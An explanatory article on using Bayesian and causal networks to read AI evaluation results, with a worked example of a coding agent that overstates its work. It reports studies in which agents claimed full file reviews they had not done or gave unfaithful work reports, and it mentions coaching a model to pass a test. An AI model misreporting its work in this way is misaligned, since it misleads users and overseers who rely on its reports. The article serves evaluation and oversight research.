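# Causal and Bayesian network models of AI evaluation results when data and ground truth are scarce

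## What these models are and why evaluation results need them

A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain quantities joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each quantity has a set of probabilities that depend on the quantities pointing to it. Researchers have begun to apply these networks to AI evaluations, the tests that developers and regulators run on an AI model to learn what it can do or tends to do. If the arrows stand for causes, the network is also a causal model, which describes how some property of the AI model produces its test results and its behaviour in use. People who accept the causal model can use it to calculate what a test result implies about future trouble, and critics can point to the arrow or number they think is wrong.

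The method is older than its use on AI. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, whose analysts split a catastrophic failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined these into an estimate for the whole. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of that technique on a complex engineered system. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s for reasoning with probabilities, and later added a calculus for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions. Medical diagnosis became a common application and is probably the one most similar to AI testing, because a doctor has to infer a disease from symptoms and laboratory results and choose a treatment before being certain. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*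 (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists later networks for ship collisions and for chains of accidents in chemical plants, where recorded cases are few.

### From a score to a decision

An evaluation produces a score, but the decision about whether to release the model, and with which safeguards, concerns deployment outcomes, meaning what happens when real users give the model real work. The score and the outcomes both depend on a capability or tendency of the model that nobody observes, which statisticians call a latent property. School exams have the same difficulty, because an examiner sees a pupil's answers but not the pupil's ability. Item response theory, a family of models from psychological testing, treats ability as a hidden variable behind the answers. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) notes that it is now a classic tool for AI benchmarks too.

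A score can misrepresent the property it is meant to measure, as an example in *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)* (Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf, 2025) shows. A user asked a chatbot whether a man collecting protection money, at $800 a stop with ten minutes between stops, would have $10,000 before 7:00 if he started at 4:30. The chatbot correctly answered yes, but it also calculated that the round would take 200 minutes, which would mean he finished at 7:50. A grader who looks only at final answers would count this as a success at arithmetic. Leeb and colleagues argue that a claim that a model reasons well is a claim about what caused its answers, so a count of correct answers is not enough to support it.

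### Few data and no answer key

Nobody is close to having enough data to skip most of the theory and just count how often models with a given score later cause a given harm. Coding agents, which are AI models that write and run software with little supervision, are a good example because researchers have recently made a careful study of one of their faults, reporting work they have not done.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing collections of files in five scenarios, and compared each final report with the log of files the agent had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not open every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a full review or did not mention that files had been left unopened. The evaluation is large, with 1,140 runs, but that is only about 20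 runs for each model in each scenario. For studying how test scores relate to later incidents, the sample is only twelve, because each model has one score to compare with one deployment record.

Some of the harms that matter most are also too rare to estimate their rate from past events. For instance, California's law on frontier models concerns events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and developers have no history of such events. Models are also superseded too quickly for slow studies. In explaining a revision of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk, but that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

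Ground truth, the correct answer against which one could check a test result or a prediction, is also scarce. Smyth and colleagues had unusually good ground truth, since a log records whether an agent opened a file. It is harder to establish for real work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 395 claims that users had challenged and that the agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. Even for these, they could not classify 56, because the surviving records did not establish what state the work had been in. Ground truth is harder still to get for severe misuse. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether an AI model helped, and that attacks carried out without AI, the baseline for any estimate of its effect,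 are becoming hard to find.

Yang and colleagues also examined a random sample of 435 work reports from real sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them, so the fault that Smyth and colleagues measured in a test also occurs in real use. The two percentages are not comparable because the models and tasks differ, and because the 37% is the share of all sampled reports with any false or unsupported claim, while the 80% is the share of reviews already known to be incomplete that concealed their gaps. Estimating the field figure from the test figure requires assumptions about how the two are connected, and a causal model is a way to write those assumptions down.

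### The parts of a network

The following example and its numbers are invented. A developer suspects that a new coding agent may tend to report work it has not done. The developer assumes that the agent either has this tendency or does not, and runs one test, whose result is either flagged or clean. After release, a deployment incident may or may not occur. For example, a customer might ship software relying on a security check that the agent never ran.

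The graph has three variables. Tendency is at the top, with one arrow down to Test result and another down to Incident. No arrow joins Test result and Incident.

Each variable has a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of its states for every combination of states of the variables that point to it. No variable points to Tendency, so its table holds only the prior, which is the developer's probability before the test that the agent has the tendency. Here the prior is 0.20. The table for Test result holds two numbers. The test flags an agent that has the tendency with probability 0.70 (the sensitivity) and an agent that doesn't with probability 0.10 (the false alarm rate, which corresponds to a specificity of 0.90). The table for Incident also needs two numbers, the probability of an incident with the tendency (*a*) and without it (*b*). Before release, a developer has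 little to base *a* and *b* on.

(An actual tendency comes in degrees, and 0.20 would be a kind prior for the agents of 2026. Every model that Smyth and colleagues tested gave a misleading report in at least 59% of its incomplete runs.)

The missing arrow matters as much as the two that are there. It stands for conditional independence: for someone who already knew whether the agent had the tendency, the test result would add nothing to a forecast of incidents. In symbols,

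P(incident | tendency, test result) = P(incident | tendency).

The developer does not know whether the agent has the tendency, so the test result is informative: a flag raises the probability of the tendency and therefore of an incident. The assumption that flags and incidents are linked only through the tendency could well be false. If a faulty logging tool both triggered flags in the test and caused failures for customers, flags and incidents would be correlated for a reason unrelated to the agent's honesty. The graph would then need another variable for the tool, which is a confounder, meaning a common cause of both.

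Independence assumptions also save numbers. Under the graph, the probability of any combination of states is a product of entries from the three tables:

P(tendency, test result, incident) = P(tendency) × P(test result | tendency) × P(incident | tendency).

That takes five numbers, where an unrestricted table for three yes-or-no variables takes seven. The saving is small here but grows quickly with more variables. Ten such variables need 1,023 numbers without a graph, but at most 80 with a graph in which no variable has more than three arrows pointing to it. This saving is a large part of the appeal when every number has to come from an expensive test or an expert's judgement.

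### What one test result is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a cause after one has seen an effect. For a flagged test it reads

P(tendency | flagged) = P(flagged | tendency) × P(tendency) / P(flagged).

The rule is easier to follow with whole numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 agents, the developer knows equally little about each, and 200 of them have the tendency.

| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
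|---|---|---|---|
| Has the tendency | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Does not have it | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 flagged agents, 140 have the tendency, so a flag raises the probability from 0.20 to 140/220, or about 0.64. Of the 780 unflagged agents, 60 have it, so a clean result lowers the probability to 60/780, or about 0.077. These probabilities after the evidence are called posteriors.

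Doing the same calculation in odds separates the effect of the test from the effect of the prior. The prior odds are 1 to 4. A flag is seven times as probable with the tendency as without it (0.70 against 0.10), so it multiplies the odds by seven, to 7 to 4. A clean result is a third as probable with the tendency as without it (0.30 against 0.90), so it lowers the odds to 1 to 12. A developer who started from even odds would end at 1 to 3, a probability of 0.25, after the same clean result, so two people who agree about the test can still disagree about the agent if their priors differ.

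A clean result from this test is fairly weak evidence because the test misses 30% of bad agents. Eliminating every false alarm would only reduce the probability that an agent is bad after a clean result from 0.077 to 0.070, while raising the sensitivity to 0.95 would reduce it to about 0.014. A developer who wants to trust clean results and has money for only one improvement should therefore raise the sensitivity. Running more tests can also help, but much less if they all miss the same bad agents.

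The arrow to Incident lets the developer use the test result to update the probability of an incident. Before the test, that probability is 0.20*a* + 0.80*b*. After a clean result, it is 0.077*a* + 0.923*b*. If agents without the tendency almost never cause this kind of incident, so that *b* is close to zero, a clean result lowers this probability to a little under two-fifths of its earlier value, whatever the value of *a*. The developer can make that relative claim without any deployment data, but needs to know *a* to make an absolute one.

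### Seeing a clean result and making one

All of this assumes that the developer only observes the test result. Suppose instead that an engineer trains the agent on the test's own tasks until it passes, and that the training doesn't change how the agent reports elsewhere. The result is clean again, but the probability of the tendency stays at 0.20, because the result would have been clean whether or not the agent had the tendency.

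This is an intervention: someone sets a variable from outside, as opposed to observing the value it happens to take. In Pearl's notation,

P(tendency | test result = clean) ≈ 0.077, but P(tendency | do(test result = clean)) = 0.20.

On the graph, an intervention on a variable deletes the arrows that point into it and leaves the rest alone. Intervening on Test result deletes the arrow from Tendency, so the result is no longer evidence about the tendency or incidents. If the developer instead intervenes on Tendency by training the habit out of the agent, both outgoing arrows remain, so the test's flags fall to the false alarm rate and incidents fall to *b*. The effects of an intervention travel only forwards along the arrows, but an observation can give information in both directions.

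Probabilities alone cannot determine which way an arrow should point. A network with an arrow from Test result to Tendency, and with suitable tables, would reproduce every entry in the table of 1,000 agents, but it would also imply that coaching an agent through the test makes it honest. Both graphs work equally well for updating on results that nobody has tampered with, but only the causal graph, with its arrow from Tendency to Test result, is safe to use when choosing what to do about the agent.

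### Capability cut-offs

Most developers' published safety frameworks instead define levels of dangerous capability in advance and attach consequences to reaching them. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model at its High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at its Critical level it also requires safeguards during development.

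A rule of this kind is useful because it commits a company before commercial pressure arrives and because outsiders can understand it. But it is hard to apply when a model is close to a threshold. After two and a half years with such a policy, Anthropic found its pre-set levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a threshold has been passed.

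OpenAI went through something similar in public. On August 18, 2026, it said that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and that it had changed several safety practices and was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the threshold, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied Astra's release on September 3. In August, the company was therefore already acting on a probability it had not stated.

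In *Toward Risk Thresholds*, Jackson and colleagues object to both the yes-or-no form of these rules and their wording. Terms such as "meaningful" and "significant" leave the boundary open to interpretation, and the baseline for comparison is often unclear. They did find a few rules with numbers. The developer Magic wrote of a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack, and Meta wrote of vulnerabilities that would take an expert team a month to find. OpenAI once had a numerical test, a doubling of an operator's productivity, but later dropped it.

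A Bayesian network still relies on judgement, and it can make matters worse if readers mistake an expert's guess for a measurement because it has two decimal places. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that practical networks simplify heavily, often down to success-or-failure variables like those in the example, and go out of date without regular maintenance. Leeb and colleagues reply to this sort of worry that a causal model can be useful without being perfect, provided its assumptions can be tested. That seems right as far as it goes, and the fair comparison is with what developers do now, which also relies on judgement. Google warns in its framework that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and a network would at least show where that judgement entered.

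To act on a probability, someone still has to decide how much risk is too much, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society more than for statistics. A developer can, however, apply the cut-off to the posterior instead of the raw test result. Suppose the rule is to withhold the invented agent whenever the probability of the tendency exceeds 0.05. A clean test leaves that probability at 0.077, so the developer would withhold the agent whatever the test result, and could have worked this out before running the test.

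## Choosing the variables and drawing the arrows

The developer of the invented coding agent cannot release it after one clean test, because the probability of the tendency would still be 0.077, above the cut-off of 0.05. A second clean test might lower it enough, depending on what the two tests have in common. The graph's structure, meaning its variables and the arrows that join them, represents what they share. Jackson and colleagues treat choosing the structure as a separate step from filling in the probabilities. It has to come first, because the arrows determine which probabilities are needed.

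### Working back from the decision

It is easiest to start with the decision, because it determines which outcome to model. If the decision is whether to sell the agent to business customers next month, a usable outcome is that, within 90 days, at least one customer ships software that relies on a check the agent never ran. "Harm from the agent" would be too vague to have a probability. Jackson and colleagues start from the wording of a risk threshold and split each element into variables until they have covered the whole threshold. One of their example variables is the quality of the malicious payload that an AI model writes for an attacker, and one of its possible states is "expert-level".

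The builder then lists the latent properties that could produce the outcome. An agent might report a check it never ran because it tends to overstate its work, or because a command failed and it did not notice. These faults need different remedies, so the builder should give them separate variables if an available test can distinguish them. Otherwise, separating them only adds probabilities that someone has to guess.

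The modeler also has to decide how broadly to define each property. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter on building evaluations, distinguishes between the capability a test is meant to measure, the kind of task used to measure it, and the particular questions in the current version. School word problems and research-level problems are both used to test mathematical ability, but a model could do well on one and badly on the other. For the coding agent, "reports undone work on customers' jobs" is about as broad as the outcome requires, while "dishonesty" is so much broader that no single test could measure it.

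Each test is then a noisy measurement, with an arrow from the property to the score and further arrows from whatever else affects the score, such as the grader, the time limit or the wording of the prompt. Leeb and colleagues treat wording as a mediator, a variable on the path from a cause to its effect. The underlying task shapes the wording, and the wording affects the response. A score obtained with a single wording therefore depends partly on chance. A model's recognition that it is being tested also adds error, but that error is likely to run in one direction.

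The last group of variables describes the conditions of use, which are the agent's tools, its users and the safeguards around it. Jackson and colleagues note that the same capability may be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another. Suppose the developer can install a log check, a program that, before the customer sees a work report, compares it with the record of what the agent did. Log check becomes a new variable with an arrow to Incident. The probability of an incident given the tendency, previously the single number *a*, now has two values, one without the check and a smaller one with it. The probability *b* splits in the same way.

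A Bayesian network can't contain a cycle, but some variables affect each other. Incidents lead developers to tighten safeguards, and tighter safeguards reduce incidents. The usual solution is to give each variable a date, so that incidents in January affect safeguards in February, which affect incidents in March. Jackson and colleagues warn in their workshop paper that this adds a lot of parameters. The alternative is to keep a static graph and revise it often.

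### Which way the arrow runs

Some risk models leave out the latent property. Murray and colleagues proposed one such method in 2025, which Jackson and colleagues compare with Bayesian networks. It uses benchmark scores as risk indicators, which are measurable results that provide indirect evidence of risk. Experts use the scores to estimate how likely each step of an attack is to succeed. In a graph of this reasoning, the score would be a starting node with arrows to the steps.

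With this approach, nobody has to define an unobservable variable or give it a prior. An expert can look at the tasks an AI model solved and judge what an attacker could do with such a model. If the model reached its score in the ordinary way, the forecast may be just as good as one from a network that includes the unobservable variable.

A network whose arrow runs from the score to the tendency gives wrong answers when somebody changes the score directly. If an engineer coaches the agent on the test's own tasks, the network would put the probability of the tendency at 0.077, when it should still be 0.20. The network is also wrong if the engineer instead trains the tendency out. Flags should then fall from 22% of tests to 10%, but the network would still predict 22%, because no arrow leads from the tendency to the test.

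The Chinese company Moonshot carried out a real intervention of this second type in October 2026, when it removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from the environments where the model practised tasks by trial and error. The model then scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot changed a cause of the capability, and the score fell because it is an effect of the capability. If the company had instead trained the model to fail the test's tasks, the score might have fallen just as far while the model remained equally useful to attackers.

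The 9.5-point drop is a rougher guide to how much capability the model lost. Some of the practice environments may have resembled the test, so part of the drop may reflect lost familiarity with that kind of exercise. A second test in a different format would help separate lost capability from lost familiarity. Because the model is open-weight, outside developers can also train the capability back in, and a network for its deployment risk would need a variable for this.

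A property and a score can also be correlated when neither causes the other. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a developer whose careful training makes a model safe and also makes it pass a safety benchmark. If careful training is the only link, another developer can find a way to pass the benchmark without making the model safe, and making a model safer in some other way may not change its score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe an account of validity that can require a causal relationship between the property and the measurement, although they prefer to assess the inferences that people draw from scores. The causal requirement is useful when building a network, because anyone who can't explain how the property would produce the model's answers should probably draw a common cause and no direct arrow.

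### Leaked questions and selected results

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in the training data. On the graph, it is an arrow to the score from a variable that might be called Exposure, separate from the arrow from the property to the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka list independence between test data and model among the conditions for reading a score as an estimate of performance on new cases, and contamination violates that condition.

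*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure separately from skill. Singh built 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers, and made the right answer depend on a secret link between a code and a value, which skill could not reveal. For each of two AI models and two programming languages, Singh trained two copies and showed each copy the links for a different half of the tasks, so every task had one copy that had seen its answer and one that had not. Copies that had not seen the answer scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Exposure raised accuracy by between 3.22 and 10.66 percentage points.

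Rewording the tasks hardly changed the gain. Moving them to an equivalent database layout or programming interface still left a gain of 2.80 to 5.60 points. Subtracting these figures from real benchmark scores would be a mistake, because skill also produces right answers there and the effect varied more than threefold even within the experiment.

How much contamination matters depends on the decision. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared the results of 47 public models on original and paraphrased benchmark questions, and found that contamination mostly raised scores uniformly and rarely changed the ranking. That is good news for somebody choosing between models, but not for a regulator applying a fixed cut-off. Singh's experiment is also a reason to doubt that paraphrases reveal the whole effect: if a leaked answer helps nearly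 as much on the reworded question, the difference between the two versions will be too small. (Singh's tasks keep the same secret link under every wording, which may make the gain unusually easy to carry over.)

Suppose there is a one in four chance that the test's tasks were in the coding agent's training data, whether or not the agent has the tendency, and that an exposed agent always passes. Of the 200 agents in every 1,000 that have the tendency, 95 would now get a clean result instead of 60. Of the other 800, 740 would get one instead of 720. The probability that an agent with a clean result has the tendency is then 95/835, or about 0.114. A flag is still as strong evidence of the tendency as before, because exposed agents are never flagged.

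Fresh questions help only partly. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that a developer who knows what kind of task to expect can specialise in it without having seen any of the questions.

Selective reporting happens after the measurement, so the arrow runs from the result to whether anyone publishes it. Readers see only the published results. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites research showing that selective reporting by commercial developers distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models.

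Suppose the coding agent's developer runs the test three times, with independent errors, and publishes a single clean result if it gets one. The probability of at least one clean run is 1 − 0.70³, or 0.657, for an agent with the tendency and 0.999 for an agent without it. Because both kinds of agent will usually produce a clean run, a reader who knows the developer's rule should put the probability of the tendency at about 0.14. If the reader learned that all three runs were clean, that probability would fall below 0.01. The network should therefore include the number of runs and the rule for publishing them, and a reviewer should ask for both.

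Selecting on a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it, can also create a correlation between unrelated things. Leeb and colleagues trace many spurious correlations in datasets to this kind of selection. If developers publicised a model whenever it was either very capable or very safe, the capable models among those publicised would tend to look less safe than the others, even if capability and safety were unrelated.

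### Tests that share a flaw

The developer can now work out how much a second clean result would lower the probability of the tendency, assuming the second test has the same error rates as the first. If the two tests err independently, the second clean result divides the odds by three again, from 1:12 to 1:36, and the probability falls from 0.077 to 0.027. If they share every flaw, the second result always repeats the first and the probability stays at 0.077. The table gives the numbers out of 1,000 agents for both cases and for one halfway between, where the probability of a second clean result after the first is midway between its value under independence and 1.

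| Errors of the two tests | Clean twice, with the tendency | Clean twice, without it | Probability of the tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18 | 648 | 0.027 |
| Halfway | 39 | 684 | 0.054 |
| All shared | 60 | 720 | 0.077 |

The cut-off is 0.05, so the developer would release the agent in the first row and withhold it in the other two. All three rows use the same error rates and the same pair of results.

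The two tests could share a flaw if both use jobs that take a few minutes, while some agents invent work only on jobs that take hours. The builder therefore adds a variable, between Tendency and the two tests, for whether the tendency shows on short jobs. Without this variable, the network counts one piece of evidence twice. A long job would be a better second test, even if it were somewhat less accurate than the first, because it could catch agents that the first is bound to miss.

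Scores on benchmarks of general ability share a much broader cause, the size of the AI model. Larger models do better at most things, so scores on different benchmarks rise together. Factor analysis, a standard method for finding a few hidden variables behind many scores, does not account for size. When Kearns applied it to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, the dominant factor appeared to be a stand-in for size. Kearns' own model has arrows from size to several capabilities and from those capabilities to the scores, and it allows for measurement error. After adjusting for the number of parameters in each statistical model, it fitted the data better than factor analysis. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than a model based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

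General benchmarks are plentiful and easy to run, but someone building a risk model who enters five of them as separate evidence of hacking ability may mostly be counting the AI model's size five times. If the graph includes size, a good score in history or grammar should barely raise the estimate of hacking ability beyond what size already implies.

Correlations often can't determine which graph is right. Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that language models did better at arithmetic when the numbers in a question were common in their training data. Leeb and colleagues first draw a number's frequency as a confounder that influences both the questions and the accuracy. Because the experiments established only a correlation, Leeb and colleagues also draw a second graph, in which an unknown factor influences both frequency and accuracy. Adding rare numbers to the training data would be expected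 to help only if the first graph is right. A researcher who had never looked at the training data might have missed both explanations and concluded that some numbers are inherently difficult.

### When the recorded outcome is a proxy

Outcomes can be as hard to measure as properties. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examines prediction software that supports decisions in fields such as medicine, criminal justice and child welfare. These programs usually predict a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one people care about. For example, a hospital may want to know a patient's medical need but have data only on the cost of care. The paper draws these two outcomes as separate nodes linked by a measurement model, just as a test links a property to a score.

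The coding agent should be modeled the same way. The developer cares about incidents but will probably have records of complaints. Customers complain only when they notice a problem, and they have less reason to look for one if the agent claims to have run a security check. An agent that conceals its omissions better will therefore receive fewer complaints. Yang and colleagues' collection of inaccurate claims is similarly limited to claims that a user challenged and the agent then admitted were wrong, so a network fitted to it would partly capture what makes users suspicious.

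To find problems of this kind, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from earlier work. The builder imagines a program that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly, then lists the worries that would remain. Even if the developer could predict complaints perfectly, they would still know nothing about the faulty software that nobody had complained about. They could learn about it by auditing a random sample of finished jobs, but not by collecting more complaint data.

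A decision that affects the outcome, such as whether to release an agent, introduces further biases. Withheld agents produce no deployment record, so the data cover only agents that tested well. If the developer installs the log check mainly on agents it distrusts, the check may keep their incidents low, and a careless analyst could conclude that the tendency is harmless. An unrecorded influence on both the decision and the outcome is worse. Sales staff might steer doubtful agents towards careful customers without writing it down, and Guerdan and colleagues warn that the usual causal methods can't fully correct for such a confounder. The builder can at least put the release decision and the safeguards in the graph, with arrows to the outcome, and make sure somebody records them.

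### How large to make the network

Each of these corrections adds a variable, and the number of probabilities a node needs grows quickly as it gains parents. A yes/no node with five yes/no parents needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' states. If each parent has three states, it needs 243. Further assumptions can reduce the number of probabilities needed.

A model's uncertain parameters may also depend on one another. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues count 45 pairs among ten uncertain parameters, any of which might be correlated. Most current risk models assume that none are. Jackson and colleagues call this assumption "rarely justified", since an AI model that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at evading detection too. In an invented attack with five steps, each with an even chance of success, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time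 if the steps are independent, but half the time if they all succeed or fail together. Treating related steps as independent therefore understates the risk of an attack, just as treating related tests as independent makes an agent look too safe.

Experts at the workshop doubted that current data could support very complex models. When evidence is sparse and noisy, a detailed model may seem more accurate than it is, and its results can depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can justify. A small network has fewer places where a guess could go unnoticed, and a reviewer can check all of it.

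There are also good reasons to make a model more detailed. A developer deciding which safeguard to buy needs a model that includes the step where each safeguard acts. Yes/no nodes leave out partial successes, such as an attacker who gets into a network but fails to take anything. A model that covers only a few scenarios tends to understate the total risk, which is a serious fault if its purpose is to show that a system is safe.

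Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus at the workshop that the field will need several models, since the best one for checking a threshold may not be the best one for comparing safeguards. They also see value in building models on different assumptions and comparing the results. Two models may give very different estimates of expected damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order, which is enough for someone choosing a safeguard. Where the rankings differ, the assumption that causes the difference is a good candidate for the next test.

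For a single decision, it seems best to start with few variables and add another only if some plausible value of it would change what the developer does. Shared flaws meet that condition for the coding agent because they move the probability from one side of 0.05 to the other. The customer's industry probably does not, unless some industries check the agent's work and others accept it unchecked.

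## Getting the structure from experts and from AI models

The coding agent's developer could check whether the two tests share a flaw by running both on other agents and counting how often the results disagree. The tests would disagree on 22.8% of agents if their errors were independent, and on 11.4% if their errors were halfway between independent and fully shared. Twelve agents, the number that Smyth and colleagues tested, would be far too few to tell these cases apart. The probability of exactly two disagreements among twelve is about 26% in both cases, so that result would not help the developer decide. A hundred agents would usually be enough, with about 23 disagreements expected in the first case and 11 in the second, but few developers could find that many comparable agents. The comparison also assumes that each test's error rates are known.

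Some questions about structure would stay open no matter how many agents there were. Suppose that models' scores in reading, instruction following and mathematics are all correlated, but that reading and mathematics are unrelated among models with the same instruction-following score. One possible explanation is that reading improves instruction following, which improves mathematics. A second is that mathematics influences instruction following, which influences reading. A third is that instruction following influences both of the others. The graphs for these explanations allow exactly the same correlations, so no number of scores can tell them apart. But teaching a model to read better would improve its mathematics only if the first explanation is correct.

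The number of possible graphs also grows quickly with the number of variables. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, five allow 29,281 and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. Timing rules out many of these, since an incident in March can't have caused a test result in January. Experiments rule out more. Choosing among the rest depends on assumptions, which can come from a statistical method or from subject experts.

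### A graph learned from a leaderboard

Public leaderboards are among the few places with scores for thousands of models. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) starts with 4,576 models that the Open LLM Leaderboard had scored on six benchmarks. Many of these were made by fine-tuning (further training) a published base model. The base model affects every score and is therefore a confounder, so Jin and colleagues tried to identify the base of each model and succeeded for 3,360. Their main graph uses the versions of four base models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen2.5, with more than 150 versions of each.

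The graph has three latent capabilities. General problem-solving influences instruction following, which influences advanced mathematics. The method finds this graph by splitting the scores for each base model into statistically independent sources of variation, then searching for one set of capabilities and one ordering that fit all four base models. The strength of an arrow may differ between base models, but the arrows and the way capabilities produce scores must be the same. This requirement excludes many graphs that would fit a single base model.

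The result depends on several strong assumptions. Scores must be weighted sums of the capabilities, the sources of variation must be nearly independent and must not follow a bell curve, and the base models must differ enough from one another. The method also assumes that every pair of capabilities is causally connected, which Jin and colleagues concede is restrictive, since two capabilities could be correlated without either causing the other. Even if every assumption holds, the method can't distinguish a capability from a mixture of it and the capabilities above it in the graph. Jin and colleagues chose the mixtures that best matched individual benchmarks.

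They also found that the graph depends a good deal on the choice of models. They had left out a fifth base model, Qwen2-7B, because the fit was better without it. When they added two smaller ones, with 65 and 94 versions, the first capability stopped resembling general problem-solving and became a trade-off between general and specialised skills. The arrow from instruction following to mathematics remained. In a separate analysis of school and university mathematics tests, the method produced an implausible ordering, with college mathematics at the top of the graph and elementary and high-school mathematics apparently below it.

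The experimental evidence for the surviving arrow is mixed. Jin and colleagues trained base models directly on IFEval, the leaderboard's test of instruction following, and then measured their mathematics scores. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.23 to 0.28 and Qwen2.5-14B's from 0.29 to 0.32. Llama-3-8B's instruction-following score rose from 0.12 to 0.50, but its mathematics score stayed at 0.05. The arrow in the fitted graph is weaker for Llama but still present. Training on the test itself may also have taught the models IFEval's format more than the general skill, which would make the experiment a poor test of the arrow.

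Other ways of learning hidden structure have similar weaknesses. *Conditional Independent Component Analysis for Estimating Causal Structure with Latent Variables* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing methods often need restrictive assumptions and may become invalid when these fail. A leaderboard graph is probably best treated as a source of candidate arrows, especially for general capabilities. It can't supply the arrow from Tendency to Incident, because the leaderboard doesn't record incidents.

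### Drawing the graph with experts

For most risk models, then, the arrows have to come from people. Groups of experts have well-known faults, such as settling on the first answer they hear or deferring to the most senior person. The Delphi technique, which forecasters have used for decades, is meant to avoid these faults. Experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers.

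Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020) adapted the Delphi technique to Bayesian networks in *BARD* (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi), an online system built with funding from a US intelligence research agency. It is meant for analysts who have never used a Bayesian network, and comes with about four hours of training. The analysts explore the problem, choose variables, draw arrows, enter probabilities, try the network on particular scenarios and write a report. At each step they must post their own attempt before they can see anyone else's. Each analyst keeps the same pseudonym throughout so that others can follow their reasoning across steps. A facilitator assembles a group version.

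A group drawing the coding agent's network could work in the same way. Each expert sketches a graph alone, starting from the outcome and asking what directly causes it. For each possible arrow, the expert asks whether changing one variable would change the other if the rest of the sketch were held fixed. For each pair of variables without an arrow, the expert asks whether someone who already knew the values of the causes in the sketch would still learn about one variable from the other. If so, the sketch is missing an arrow or a common cause.

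One of BARD's training problems shows how a missing common cause can distort a probability estimate. A swimmer gives two samples, and both test positive for a banned drug. The probability of cheating in the network is then 95.79%. The swimmer's doctor confirms that she took a permitted medicine, which raises the false-positive rate of each sample from 2% to 10%, and the probability falls to 49.24%. A group that had not thought of medicines would have had no reason to ask the doctor about them.

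After comparing sketches, the experts discuss the differences and record a reason for each decision. Nicholson and colleagues encourage written reasons at every step, partly because they give people something specific to disagree with. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, similarly argue that detailed reasoning from the other panel members is the best guide to which way an opinion should move. Omitted arrows need a recorded reason even more than drawn ones, because a reviewer looking at the finished graph can't tell whether the experts rejected an arrow or never considered it. Some entries for the coding agent might look like this:

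| Variables | Decision | Reason | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency and Test 1 | Arrow to Test 1 | An agent with the habit also skips checks during tests | Training removes the habit, but flags remain as common |
| Test 1 and Incident | No arrow | Customers never see the result | Sales staff quote clean results, and customers check less |
| Log check and Tendency | No arrow | The check runs after the agent has finished | The developer trains the agent on what the check finds |
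| Test 1 and Test 2 | Common cause | Both use jobs of a few minutes | The two tests agree no more often than either does with a test on long jobs |

A network with six variables has 15 pairs, so a complete record would fit on two or three pages.

### How well group methods work

Experiments on BARD are encouraging, though they don't quite test what a risk modeler needs. *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* reports in full an experiment on individuals. In it, 29 people used a version of BARD without the group features, and another 30 had general training in reasoning and ordinary office software. Both groups worked on three probability problems, each designed around a tempting fallacy. Outside raters marked the reports without knowing who had used which tools. The BARD users scored substantially higher overall and on the numerical questions alone.

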